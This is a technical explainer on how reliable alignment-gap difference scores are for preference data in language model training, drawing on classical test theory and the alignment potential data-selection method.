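# How reliable are alignment gap scores? Measuring target minus current model with difference scores

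## What a remaining alignment gap is and what reliability means

An alignment gap score estimates how far an AI model still is from behaving the way its developers want. A researcher scores the target and the model's current state, then subtracts the second from the first. Psychologists call the result a difference score, and since the 1950s they have argued over whether such scores contain too much random error to be worth using. The same concern now applies to language models, because developers use gap scores to choose training data and report progress.

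Suppose a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will prefer, scores response A 3 points above response B for the same prompt. If the language model's own probabilities for the two responses imply a lead for A of only 1 point, the gap is 2 points. But a reward model trained from a different random seed might have put A ahead by 2.2 points, or by 3.9, and a small rewording of the prompt could also change the 1-point lead. Because the gap is the difference between two noisy estimates, it may be too noisy to act on.

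### Preference pairs, reward models and preference training

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a human annotator or another model has marked as better. Developers fit reward models, which score responses, to large collections of such pairs. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard recipe, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on d, A's score minus B's, through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A 3-point lead for A therefore means about a 95 percent chance that people prefer it, and a 1-point lead means about 73 percent. The level of the scores means nothing by itself, because adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged.

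Preference training trains the language model to produce more of what people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model. A later method, direct preference optimization, needs no separate reward model. It uses the stored pairs directly to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

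That method relies on algebra that lets a researcher compute a reward from the language model itself, using the ratio between the probability the model gives a response and the probability the reference copy gives it. The 1 point in the example comes from this calculation. Researchers call it the implicit reward margin and the reward model's 3 points the explicit reward margin. Huang and colleagues subtract the size of the implicit margin from the size of the explicit one and rank preference pairs by the result, which they call alignment potential.

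### Four quantities that people call gaps

The 2-point gap is an estimated target minus a current estimate, calculated separately for each preference pair or test item. Both estimates contain error.

Often the developer chooses the target, so it has no measurement error. If a developer decides that a model should give no harmful answers, and the current model gives them to 4 percent of test prompts, the gap is 4 percentage points (current minus target, because lower is better here). All the measurement error in this gap comes from estimating the current model's rate.

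Suppose the next version of the model gives harmful answers to 3 percent of the prompts. The gap has then narrowed by 1 percentage point. The target cancels out of this change, since (4 − 0) − (3 − 0) = 4 − 3, so the change is just the difference between the two model versions' measured rates, each with its own error.

The same measurements also give the share of the gap that the new version has closed, which is a quarter. This share can be unstable because it divides one noisy number by another. If the old version's rate was really 3.5 percent, the developer has closed 14 percent of the gap rather than 25.

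### True score, error and reliability

Classical test theory, the oldest theory of errors in test scores, starts from a thought experiment. Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, imagine one student taking the same test 100 times without learning from it or getting tired. In their example, the scores average 19.3 and have a standard deviation of 1.4. The average is the student's true score, where "true" means only the long-run average. The standard deviation is the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the random error in any one score. Each observed score is the true score plus an error, X = T + E.

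Applying this idea to AI models takes some care because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time, so repetition alone reveals no error. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026), which studies numbers computed from trained models, instead varies the training seed, or varies the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options. The true score is then the average over whatever the researcher varies.

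That choice can change which model comes out ahead. On ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice questions, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B beats Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contains no solved examples, but loses by 16.6 points when it contains two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points, which describes neither setting. Li and Ni therefore treat the number of examples as part of the question, since papers report it by name, and average only over wording and option order.

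Reliability describes a group of units, where a unit is anything that is scored and compared with others, such as a student, a preference pair or a model. Random errors are uncorrelated with true scores, so the variance of observed scores is the true-score variance plus the error variance. Reliability is the true-score share of that total. Traub and Rowley describe two tests whose observed scores both have a variance of 100. True scores contribute 90 on one test and 40 on the other, and errors contribute the rest, so the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.40. Someone who saw only a single column of scores from each test could not tell them apart, but on the second test 60% of the variance is error that would not repeat on a retest.

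Harvill (1991), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, gives the formula that links the two statistics:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

Both tests have a standard deviation of 10, so their standard errors are 3.2 and 7.7. Harvill's main practical point is that the standard error, unlike the reliability coefficient, applies to an individual score. Suppose the gaps in a preference dataset had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a reliability of 0.6. The standard error would be about 0.95, and a pair with an observed gap of 2 could easily have a true gap near 1. This standard error is only an average over the whole dataset. Harvill cites a study of three tests in which the largest standard error at any score level was often more than twice the smallest.

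Neither statistic reflects an error that repeats on every measurement. Traub and Rowley mention the student who is good at taking tests and whose scores overstate their knowledge. That student has a high true score, and the overstatement counts as bias. Bias damages validity, which is whether a score measures what people use it to measure.

Huang and colleagues report one such preference pair, in which the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's probabilities favored the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting with the signs kept gives a gap of 11.7 points, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and training on this pair would push the model toward the wrong answer. They call this reward noise. Whether it counts as noise in test theory depends again on what the researcher allows to vary. If newly trained reward models would mostly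 get the pair right, the 6.2 is largely random error, and averaging over several of them would shrink it. If they would all make the same mistake, the mistake is part of the true score and averaging will not remove it.

### Reliable across which units?

A test's reliability depends on who takes it. In *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010) simulated 10,000 candidates sitting an exam with a reliability of 0.9. When the 1,565 who passed sat the same exam twice more, its reliability among them was only 0.704. Their marks were closer together, with a standard deviation of 5.85 percentage points compared with 10 for the full group, so about the same amount of error made up a larger share of the variance. The standard error of measurement hardly changed, rising from 3.07 points to 3.18.

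Real exams for British physicians show the same pattern. Only candidates who have passed Part 1 may sit Part 2, and Part 2 has a lower average reliability (0.80 against 0.91) but a slightly smaller standard error. Even with a reliability of 0.9, 458 of the 1,565 simulated candidates who passed the exam failed it on a second sitting.

Leading AI models are much like the candidates who passed. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied leaderboards for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. They warn that a cluster of closely matched frontier models lowers reliability however good the benchmark is, and they advise re-estimating reliability as the set of competing models changes. A benchmark that separated last year's models well may separate this year's poorly, even if its questions haven't changed.

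Their results also depend on what is being ranked. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. When Hardy and colleagues ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability on nine benchmarks ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. When they used the same data to rank the underlying models, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Some models do well with one scaffold and poorly with another. This variation belongs in the true score if a company is choosing a finished system to deploy, but it is error if a researcher wants to know which model is better in general. *AI Cartography* (2026), an earlier paper on benchmark scores, gives the general rule that the definitions of true and error variance depend on the decision at hand.

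A single model's score therefore has no reliability until someone names the models or items to compare it with, but it can still have a standard error. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, treats its 1,000 tasks as a sample from a larger, hypothetical population of tasks and scores each task over three runs. Each model's overall score then gets a standard error with one component for the choice of tasks and another for variation between runs. This indicates how much the score might change with other tasks and new runs. It doesn't show whether the benchmark can distinguish between models, which depends on how widely the models differ.

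Researchers who give language models personality or values questionnaires have not agreed on what population to use when computing reliability. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics* and find two approaches. Many studies treat one model as a population. They prompt it to play different people, or reword the questions, and compute reliability across the responses. Others treat the model as a single individual and check whether its answers stay the same when the options are reordered or the questions paraphrased. Models often reach an internal consistency above 0.8 on multiple-choice personality tests while giving unstable answers across versions of the same test. For alignment gaps, the individual view is usually the relevant one. A high coefficient across simulated people is evidence that the questionnaire distinguishes between those people,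 but it does not show how stable the model's answers are when it is not asked to play a part.

For agents, at least, having many items does not seem to be enough to make a benchmark reliable, though Ye and colleagues also expect benchmarks to be reliable for that reason. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of their model rankings by at most about 0.10, because extra tasks do not remove the differences between scaffolds. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar argument about benchmarks graded by a language model. A judge may favor some systems over others, and with only one judge, the error from this bias stays the same size no matter how many items the benchmark has. The same objection applies to a gap score that takes its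 target from one reward model.

The units can also be test items, as when a researcher wants to know which questions are hard for a model. Li and Ni found that measuring item difficulty with a single combination of wording and option order gave a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model they tested. The same answers might still give a precise estimate of overall accuracy, since errors on separate items partly cancel in the average.

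A developer who wants to use gap scores must first decide what the units are. For choosing training data, the units are preference pairs, and the developer needs to know the reliability of gap scores across those pairs, which depends on the reliability of both margins and on how strongly the two correlate. Comparing a new version of a model with the old one involves only two units. A reliability coefficient from two units is nearly useless, so the developer needs the standard error of the difference instead.

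## Building a gap score for preference data

Before alignment potential, researchers usually selected preference pairs by a single margin. Some kept the pairs with the largest explicit margins, where the reward model predicts the clearest difference in quality. Others kept the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, where the language model barely favors either response. These rules can conflict. Huang and colleagues show a pair about whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same thing, with an explicit margin of 6.9 points and an implicit margin of 6.3. The first rule would keep this pair and the second would discard it. Because the margins differ by only 0.6 points, the language model already favors the better response almost as strongly as the reward model does, and it has little left to learn from the pair.

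### Why the two margins should match

Subtracting one margin from the other makes sense only if the two should be equal once training is finished. The argument that they should be comes from the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference copy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the exact solution, the probability of each response is the reference copy's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1.

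Call the best model's probabilities P and the reference copy's Q. Taking logarithms gives, for any response y,

reward(y) = β log[P(y)/Q(y)] + c

The constant c comes from the rescaling. It is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one response is subtracted from another:

reward(A) − reward(B) = β log[P(A)/Q(A)] − β log[P(B)/Q(B)]

The left side is the explicit margin, and the right side is the implicit margin of a perfectly trained model, so the reward model's margin is the target for the implicit margin. With β = 1, an explicit margin of 3 means training should multiply the odds of A over B by e³, or about 20, relative to the reference copy. A model with an implicit margin of 1 has so far multiplied them by about 2.7.

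### From M1 to alignment potential

Huang and colleagues start from the plain distance between the two sides, which they call M1:

M1 = |target margin − current margin|

M1 is the absolute difference between the target margin and the current margin, both of which keep their signs. The target margin comes from the true human reward, which nobody can observe. M1 is two-sided, so if the target is 3, current margins of 5 and 1 give the same gap.

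Their next version, M+, replaces the true reward with a reward model's score. It also drops the absolute value, because direct preference optimization (DPO) and a newer relative, SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen's *SimPO* (2024), both treat the label on a pair as certain and push the preferred response's margin upward. Neither method would lower a margin of 5 to 3, so a developer gains nothing by selecting that pair, which M+ scores at −2.

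Alignment potential then takes the absolute value of each margin separately:

alignment potential = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

In these datasets, the reward model also labeled which response was preferred, so the explicit margin is already positive and taking its absolute value has no effect. The change affects only pairs with a negative implicit margin, where the language model favors the response that the reward model rejected.

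| Explicit margin (target) | Implicit margin (current) | M1 | M+ | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

The bottom row is the mislabelled pair from the previous section. Its prompt contains a plot summary of the film *Zulu Dawn*, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and requests "No answer" if the question is unanswerable. The summary doesn't contain the name, but the reward model gave 11.2 points to the response "Impis" and only 5.0 to the correct response, which declined to answer. The language model's implicit reward was higher for the correct response (−3.4) than for "Impis" (−8.9). A developer using M+ would put this pair near the top of the list, but its alignment potential of 0.7 is below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

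To see whether this was typical, Huang and colleagues took the top 10 percent of pairs by each score, sampled 1,000 pairs, and asked GPT-4 which response was better. In both the Llama and Gemma datasets, GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels more often on pairs with high alignment potential than on pairs with high M+. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but the result fits the idea that strong disagreement between the two models is often a sign of a bad label.

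### What the absolute values cost

Now suppose a language model favors a flattering but false answer by 5.5 points, and the reward model correctly favors the honest one by 6.2. Alignment potential is again 0.7, so the developer passes over a pair that could have corrected a confident mistake. If training on other data then moved the implicit margin from −5.5 to 0, the score would rise to 6.2, even though the model had moved toward the target.

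This drawback may be acceptable when choosing training data, because training on a wrong label does harm, while skipping a useful pair only wastes it. The GPT-4 check doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't measure how many correct labels the absolute values push down the ranking. The drawback is much more serious when measuring how far a model still has to go, because a pair on which the model is badly wrong can show almost no gap. This is a validity problem, so more precise margins would not fix it.

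Absolute values also turn random error into bias. Suppose a language model has no real preference between two responses, but rewording the prompt moves its implicit margin up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. The signed margins average zero because the errors cancel out, but if the errors are normally distributed, the absolute values average about 0.8 points (the exact factor is √(2/π)). The bias shrinks to 0.17 points for a real margin of 1 and 0.02 points for a real margin of 2. It therefore mostly affects pairs where the model is undecided, which are the pairs a developer wants to find, and makes their gaps look too small.

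Averaging the absolute margins over many rewordings does not remove the 0.8, which is now part of what test theory calls the true score. Researchers who can repeat the measurements should average the signed margins first, then take the absolute value.

Errors in the reward model push the gap in the other direction. In their later experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses for each pair and to calculate the explicit margin. If all five responses were equally good and the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, the explicit margin would still average 2.3 times the standard deviation of the error in one response's score, compared with 1.1 times for two responses picked at random. This upward bias in the target would cancel the upward bias in the current estimate only by chance.

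### Putting both margins on one scale

Because β multiplies the implicit margin, it determines how much the current estimate counts. Suppose pair X has an explicit margin of 3 and an implicit margin of 2 before multiplication by β, while pair Y has 2 and 0.5. With β = 0.5, the gaps are 2 for X and 1.75 for Y. With β = 1, they are 1 for X and 1.5 for Y, and the order reverses. As β approaches 0, the ranking approaches a ranking by explicit margin alone. As β grows, it approaches a ranking that puts the smallest implicit margins first. Alignment potential thus contains both of the older selection rules as extremes. (Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also combine the two margins, but on the principle that larger margins are better.)

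In theory, β must be the value that sets the penalty in training, because the optimality condition holds only for that value. But this version of the score has a practical problem, because a developer wants to select data before training starts, when the language model and the reference copy are identical. Every ratio of their probabilities is then 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so DPO's implicit margin is zero for every pair and the gap is just the explicit margin.

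Huang and colleagues therefore use SimPO's implicit reward instead, which needs no reference model. It is β times the average log probability of the response's tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They justify this by treating SimPO's reward as a special case of DPO's, with length normalization and a reference model that gives every response the same probability.

It is doubtful that the two margins should still match after this substitution, though part of the argument still holds. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that if training rewards randomness in the model's responses instead of closeness to a reference copy, a response's reward under the best model is a constant plus a multiple of its log probability. The constant cancels between two responses, as before, so the explicit margin should equal that multiple of the difference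 in log probabilities. This result uses each response's total log probability, whereas SimPO divides by length. Çağatan and Akgün stress that the division does not follow from their derivation. They describe it as an empirical fix, needed because training without it pushes models toward exploiting length.

Dividing by length puts pairs of different lengths on different scales. It shrinks the difference between two 100-token responses 100-fold, but the difference between two 20-token responses only 20-fold, so no single β can undo both. If the two responses in a pair differ in length, dividing can even change the sign of the difference. For example, if the preferred response has 200 tokens with an average log probability of −0.5, and the rejected response has 50 tokens with an average of −1, the preferred response's average is 0.5 higher but its total is 50 lower (−100 versus −50).

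DPO's implicit margin measures how far training has moved a model from its reference copy, while SimPO's substitute measures which response the model assigns a higher probability per token, including any difference that existed before preference training began. Meng and colleagues compared the two on a model trained with DPO. Among the training pairs where DPO's reward was higher for the preferred response, almost half had a higher average log probability for the rejected response.

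SimPO training also doesn't aim for the explicit margin. Its objective uses one fixed target margin for all pairs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize this in *AlphaDPO* because it ignores how strong each preference is. So the theory gives a reason to compare a target margin with a current one, but it doesn't guarantee that the numbers Huang and colleagues subtract are in the same units.

To put the margins on a common scale, they divide each absolute margin by its standard deviation across the dataset, then multiply the implicit one by a weight, α, which they pick from 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 5. Because the score is a weighted difference, a pair that scores zero has not necessarily reached its target. The score can rank pairs within one dataset, but it doesn't measure how far each pair is from its target.

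The choice of α also determines which margin affects the ranking more. After the rescaling, both margins have a standard deviation of 1, so if they are uncorrelated, the implicit margin contributes α²/(1 + α²) of the score's variance. That is 96 percent at α = 5, 86 percent at 2.5 and 20 percent at 0.5. Huang and colleagues used all three values in different experiments. At α = 5, ranking by the score is close to the old rule of picking the smallest implicit margins, and the score's reliability depends almost entirely on how reliably the researcher can measure the implicit margin.

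### How well the selected data worked

The main selection experiment used two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. For each, Huang and colleagues started from a public dataset of the model's own responses, with preference labels from the reward model ArmoRM. They kept the 40 percent of pairs with the highest alignment potential, about 24,000, and trained the model on them with SimPO. For comparison, they trained on the 40 percent with the largest explicit margins, the 40 percent with the smallest implicit margins, and a random 40 percent.

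They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder technical ones. On both, a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the percentage of wins. Alignment potential beat all three alternatives on both benchmarks and for both models. Its gains over random selection were 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, using the length-corrected score, and 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. It also came first with labels from another reward model, PairRM, and when they trained Gemma with DPO.

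Meng and colleagues give a rough idea of the error in such scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct after various kinds of preference training, they report standard deviations of about 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 95 percent confidence intervals of about ±2 points on Arena-Hard. If two models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 on Arena-Hard. On that assumption, the 2.5-point gain could easily be due to chance, while the other three gains are each at least three standard errors.

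These margins of error reflect the limited number of test questions, but not the variation between training runs. The appendices of Huang and colleagues' paper contain no repeated runs or error bars that would show this variation, which can be large. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) describes DPO experiments on three 7-billion-parameter models in which changing only the random seed could lead to qualitatively different results, especially near certain values of β. The random baseline is also uncertain because another random 40 percent might have scored differently.

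Benchmarks test the selected data better than margins would, because a wider margin does not always mean a better model. For logic tasks on LLaMA-2-7B, *The Viscosity of Logic* reports a correlation of −0.91 between the DPO margin and capability. Meng and colleagues saw a milder mismatch when they raised SimPO's fixed target margin. The trained model ranked more and more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

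Huang and colleagues also tried alignment potential on data the models generated themselves. They started with 10,000 pairs from ordinary prompts, had the language model rewrite those prompts into new ones and answer them, and labelled the answers with ArmoRM. They then added the 10,000 new pairs with the highest alignment potential to the original set. They compared this with a rival method, eva, which adds the new pairs with the largest explicit margins, and with adding 10,000 pairs from additional ordinary prompts. The table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score followed by the Arena-Hard score.

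| Model and training method | More ordinary prompts | Largest explicit margins (eva) | Highest alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 42.7 / 35.0 | 40.0 / 31.4 | 42.8 / 35.4 |
| Llama, SimPO | 35.8 / 28.5 | 41.1 / 32.6 | 43.8 / 34.6 |
| Gemma, DPO | 62.6 / 56.4 | 63.3 / 56.0 | 63.9 / 56.6 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 66.4 / 53.5 | 66.8 / 61.0 | 66.9 / 60.9 |

For Llama, alignment potential beats eva by 2 to 4 points throughout. Three of those four leads are under two standard errors by the rough figures above, though all four are in the same direction. For Gemma with SimPO, the two methods score essentially the same, apart from a lead of 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 without the length correction. Compared with using ordinary prompts, the rewriting and selecting gained Llama with DPO only 0.1 points on one benchmark and 0.4 on the other.

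The order of the steps also matters. When Huang and colleagues selected the prompts first and then rewrote them, as eva originally did, the Arena-Hard result for Gemma with SimPO went from a tie to a 5-point lead for alignment potential. In that setup, both methods did slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2 than adding ordinary prompts.

The Llama results in the table used α = 5, where the ranking depends almost entirely on the implicit margin. Eva uses only the explicit margin. The self-play experiment had no condition that used the implicit margin alone, so the advantage over eva may come from using the language model's own preferences rather than from measuring a gap. The 40 percent experiment includes that condition, so it is better evidence for combining the two margins.

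The paper gives the value of α for each experiment, but not how it was chosen or what the benchmark results were at other values. For Gemma, α was 2.5 in the self-play comparison and 0.5 in a test of dataset size. In that test, 30,000 selected pairs beat the full set of about 60,000 ordinary pairs by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.4 on Arena-Hard. If the choice of α depended on benchmark results, part of the advantage comes from tuning, since the single-margin rules have no weight to tune. Huang and colleagues list the need to tune α as a limitation.

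### The convergence theorem

Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO training can be faster when it always uses the pair with the largest gap (M1) instead of random pairs. With the best possible learning rate at each step, largest-gap training needs less than half as many steps as random training to shrink the model's overall error by any given factor.

For each of the n possible responses to a prompt, the proof subtracts the true reward from the model's implicit reward. Training is complete when this difference is the same for every response, so its variance across responses, V, measures the remaining error. A training step on two responses whose differences are d apart lowers V by d²/(2n). For a random pair, d² averages 2V, so a step removes 1/n of the error on average. For the pair that is furthest apart, d² is at least 4V, so a step removes at least 2/n of the error. In a simulation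 with ten possible responses, random selection needed about six times as many steps as choosing the furthest pair.

The proof's setting is much simpler than real training. Its model has a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt, so it can't generalize from one pair to another. The training procedure recalculates the gaps after each step, whereas the experiments on existing datasets scored every pair once, before training. The proof also assumes that the true reward is known, so M1 contains no error. When margins are estimated, the largest gap often belongs to a pair with a large error, a case of regression toward the mean.

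The theorem is about M1, not alignment potential. The two scores disagree most on pairs where the language model strongly favors the response that the reward model rejected. A developer who applied the theorem's rule to the reward model's scores would train early on the mislabelled *Zulu Dawn* pair, which has a gap of 11.7. Huang and colleagues added the absolute values to avoid this kind of pair.

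## Calculating the reliability of a gap

The less reliable the gap scores are, the more often the largest gaps come from measurement error. A gap can be much less reliable than either of the two estimates behind it, so checking the estimates separately is not enough. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025) point out in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data* that, under the professional standards for human testing, the reliability of a difference should be reported whenever someone acts on it.

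### Deriving the formula

The derivation assumes that each estimate is a true score plus random error. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that nearly all widely used static benchmarks rely on this assumption without stating it.

Let s₁ be the standard deviation of the target estimate across the units and r₁ its reliability. Let s₂ and r₂ be the same figures for the current estimate, and let c be the correlation between the two estimates. By the ordinary rule for the variance of a difference,

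observed variance of the gap = s₁² + s₂² − 2c·s₁·s₂

Reliability is the share of this variance that comes from true scores. The target's true-score variance is r₁s₁², and the current estimate's is r₂s₂². The last term stays as it is. If the errors in the two estimates have nothing to do with each other, they cannot make the estimates rise and fall together, so all the covariance comes from the true scores:

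true variance of the gap = r₁s₁² + r₂s₂² − 2c·s₁·s₂

Dividing the second line by the first gives the reliability of the gap:

reliability = (r₁s₁² + r₂s₂² − 2c·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c·s₁·s₂)

When the two estimates have the same standard deviation, this simplifies to

reliability = (mean reliability − c) / (1 − c)

where the mean reliability is the average of r₁ and r₂. The table applies the short formula to two estimates that each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.80.

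| Correlation between the estimates | True variance of the gap | Error variance of the gap | Reliability of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The error variance is the same in every row, because each estimate has an error variance of 0.2 and subtracting one random error from another adds their variances. The true variance shrinks because subtraction removes the variation that the two margins share. For example, both the reward model and the language model give large margins to preference pairs that contain one obviously bad response. This shared variation should be removed, since the developer wants to know what the language model has yet to learn. But the errors in the two margins differ, so they stay in the gap.

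This is why the difference between two positively correlated measures is usually less reliable than either measure, as Edwards (2001) notes in *Ten Difference Score Myths*. Edwards adds that the actual figure must be determined empirically. For preference data, the evidence so far suggests a low correlation. On four preference datasets, Deng and colleagues found that margins from a reward model hardly correlated with implicit margins from a DPO-trained language model. But implicit margins from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of the same language model correlated strongly. If a developer used the larger model's margins as the target for the smaller one, the gap would therefore fall near the bottom of the table.

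### Observed and true correlations

A low correlation is only good news if the two estimates are reliable. Random error weakens any correlation, so two noisy measures of nearly the same thing can look almost unrelated. The observed correlation c and the correlation between the true scores, ρ, are linked by Spearman's formula:

c = ρ × √(r₁r₂)

Suppose a developer observes a correlation of 0.15 between explicit and implicit margins. If both margins have a reliability of 0.80, the gap has a reliability of 0.76. If both have a reliability of 0.20, the true correlation is 0.75 and the gap's reliability is 0.06. Deng and colleagues' result fits either case, since it doesn't include the reliability of the margins.

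Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, use Spearman's formula to replace the observed correlation with the true one. For two estimates with equal standard deviations and the same reliability r, the result is

reliability of the gap = r(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρr)

This version is the right one for deciding whether better measurement is worthwhile. Suppose a developer starts from the row of the table with a correlation of 0.6, where the gap's reliability is 0.50, and raises both reliabilities from 0.80 to 0.90. With less error in both estimates, c would rise to 0.675 and the gap's reliability would rise to 0.69. The short formula with c still at 0.6 would overestimate the gap's reliability at 0.75.

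When the true correlation is very high, the gap can be unreliable even if both estimates are reliable. With a true correlation of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.9 for both estimates, the gap's reliability is only 0.47. To bring it above 0.7, both estimates would need a reliability of about 0.96, compared with about 0.89 if the true correlation were 0.7.

Some AI measurements are this reliable. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked four language models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, and the share of correct answers per question had reliabilities between 0.966 and 0.996. If two estimates each had a reliability of 0.97 and their true correlation was 0.9, the gap between them would have a reliability of 0.76. Cacioli counted only variation between repeated answers as error, so the reliabilities would probably be lower if the wording of the questions also varied.

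Successful training makes the gap less reliable, because the model's true margins move closer to the target margins and the true gaps vary less. Suppose the target margins have a true variance of 0.8, both estimates have an error variance of 0.2, and the model has covered the same fraction of the way to the target on every pair. The gap's reliability is 0.33 when the model is halfway to the target and 0.11 when it is three-quarters of the way. If the model had reached every target, all the differences between observed gaps would be error.

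### When one estimate varies more than the other

Textbook warnings about difference scores mostly use the short formula. Williams and Zimmerman object that this formula assumes equal standard deviations, the case in which the difference between two equally reliable estimates is least reliable. Chiou and Spreng (1996), in *The Reliability of Difference Scores*, also blame part of the bad reputation of difference scores on unrealistic assumptions in the classical formula.

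In one of Williams and Zimmerman's examples, the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.5. The difference has a reliability of 0.89 when the more reliable measure's standard deviation is ten times the other's, and 0.55 when the standard deviations are equal.

The drawback of this improvement is that the less variable measure then has little effect on the difference. In the example with a reliability of 0.89, the absolute correlation between the difference and the more variable measure is above 0.99. The difference is reliable because it is almost a copy of that measure. The next table shows the same effect for a gap whose target estimate varies more than the current one, where both estimates have a reliability of 0.80 and their observed correlation is 0.6.

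| Target's standard deviation ÷ current estimate's | Reliability of the gap | Correlation of the gap with the target estimate | Correlation of the gap with the current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

From the second row on, the last column is positive, so pairs on which the model already has a large margin tend to have larger gaps. A developer who chose pairs with large gaps to find ones the model had not yet learned would be selecting slightly in the wrong direction. The reliability coefficient does not reflect this problem and even rises.

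In alignment potential, the weight α that Huang and colleagues put on the implicit margin sets the ratio of the two margins' standard deviations. Suppose the explicit margins have a reliability of 0.9, the implicit ones 0.6, and the two are uncorrelated. The score's reliability is then 0.84 at α = 0.5, 0.64 at α = 2.5 and 0.61 at α = 5. A developer could raise the score's reliability by lowering α, without measuring either margin more precisely, so higher reliability alone is not a reason to prefer one α to another.

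The ratio can also change during training. DPO's implicit margins start at zero and spread out as the model learns, so early in training the gap is mostly the reward model's margin.

### Linked errors

All of these calculations assume that the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated. Williams and Zimmerman's earlier paper, *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* (1977), shows that this assumption does not follow from defining a true score as a long-run average. Under that definition, errors are uncorrelated with true scores, but the errors on two tests may still be correlated with each other.

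Suppose a language model judge grades two answers to each prompt, one from a human expert (the target) and one from the model under development (the current state). On some prompts the judge happens to grade both answers one point too high, but the gap between the grades is still correct.

Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, advise against difference scores for most purposes, but they also work out how to calculate the reliability of a difference in this situation. They call two measurements linked if they share the conditions under which someone made them, such as a single sitting or the same observer. The calculation needs two correlations. The linked correlation comes from the scores as the researcher collected them, for example with one judge grading both answers. The independent correlation comes from scores made under separate conditions, with one judge grading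 the expert's answers and another grading the model's. For equal standard deviations,

reliability = (mean reliability − independent correlation) / (1 − linked correlation)

The numerator measures true variance, so it must use the correlation that shared errors have not inflated. The denominator is the variance of the observed gaps, including the effect of shared errors.

For example, two estimates might each have a reliability of 0.80, with an independent correlation of 0.40 and a linked correlation of 0.50. If different judges grade the two answers, the gap's reliability is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. If the same judge grades both, it is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. The true variance is the same in both cases, but using the same judge halves the gap's error variance because the shared errors cancel.

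A developer who has only the linked correlation and uses it in both the numerator and the denominator gets (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The ordinary formula treats the extra correlation as shared true variance, so it gives a lower reliability even though the design has made the gap more reliable.

Linking can also make the gap less reliable. Cronbach and Furby describe measuring reading speed and comprehension on the same passages, where a reader who speeds up understands less. A judge who must divide ten points between two answers creates the same problem, because any extra points given to one answer by mistake are taken from the other. If this lowered the linked correlation in the example to 0.30, the gap's reliability would drop to 0.57.

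Subtraction cancels only the error that affects both scores equally. If leniency adds a full point to the expert's score and half a point to the model's, half a point of error remains in the gap. If a judge favors the model's own writing style, the error affects only the model's score, so all of it remains in the gap.

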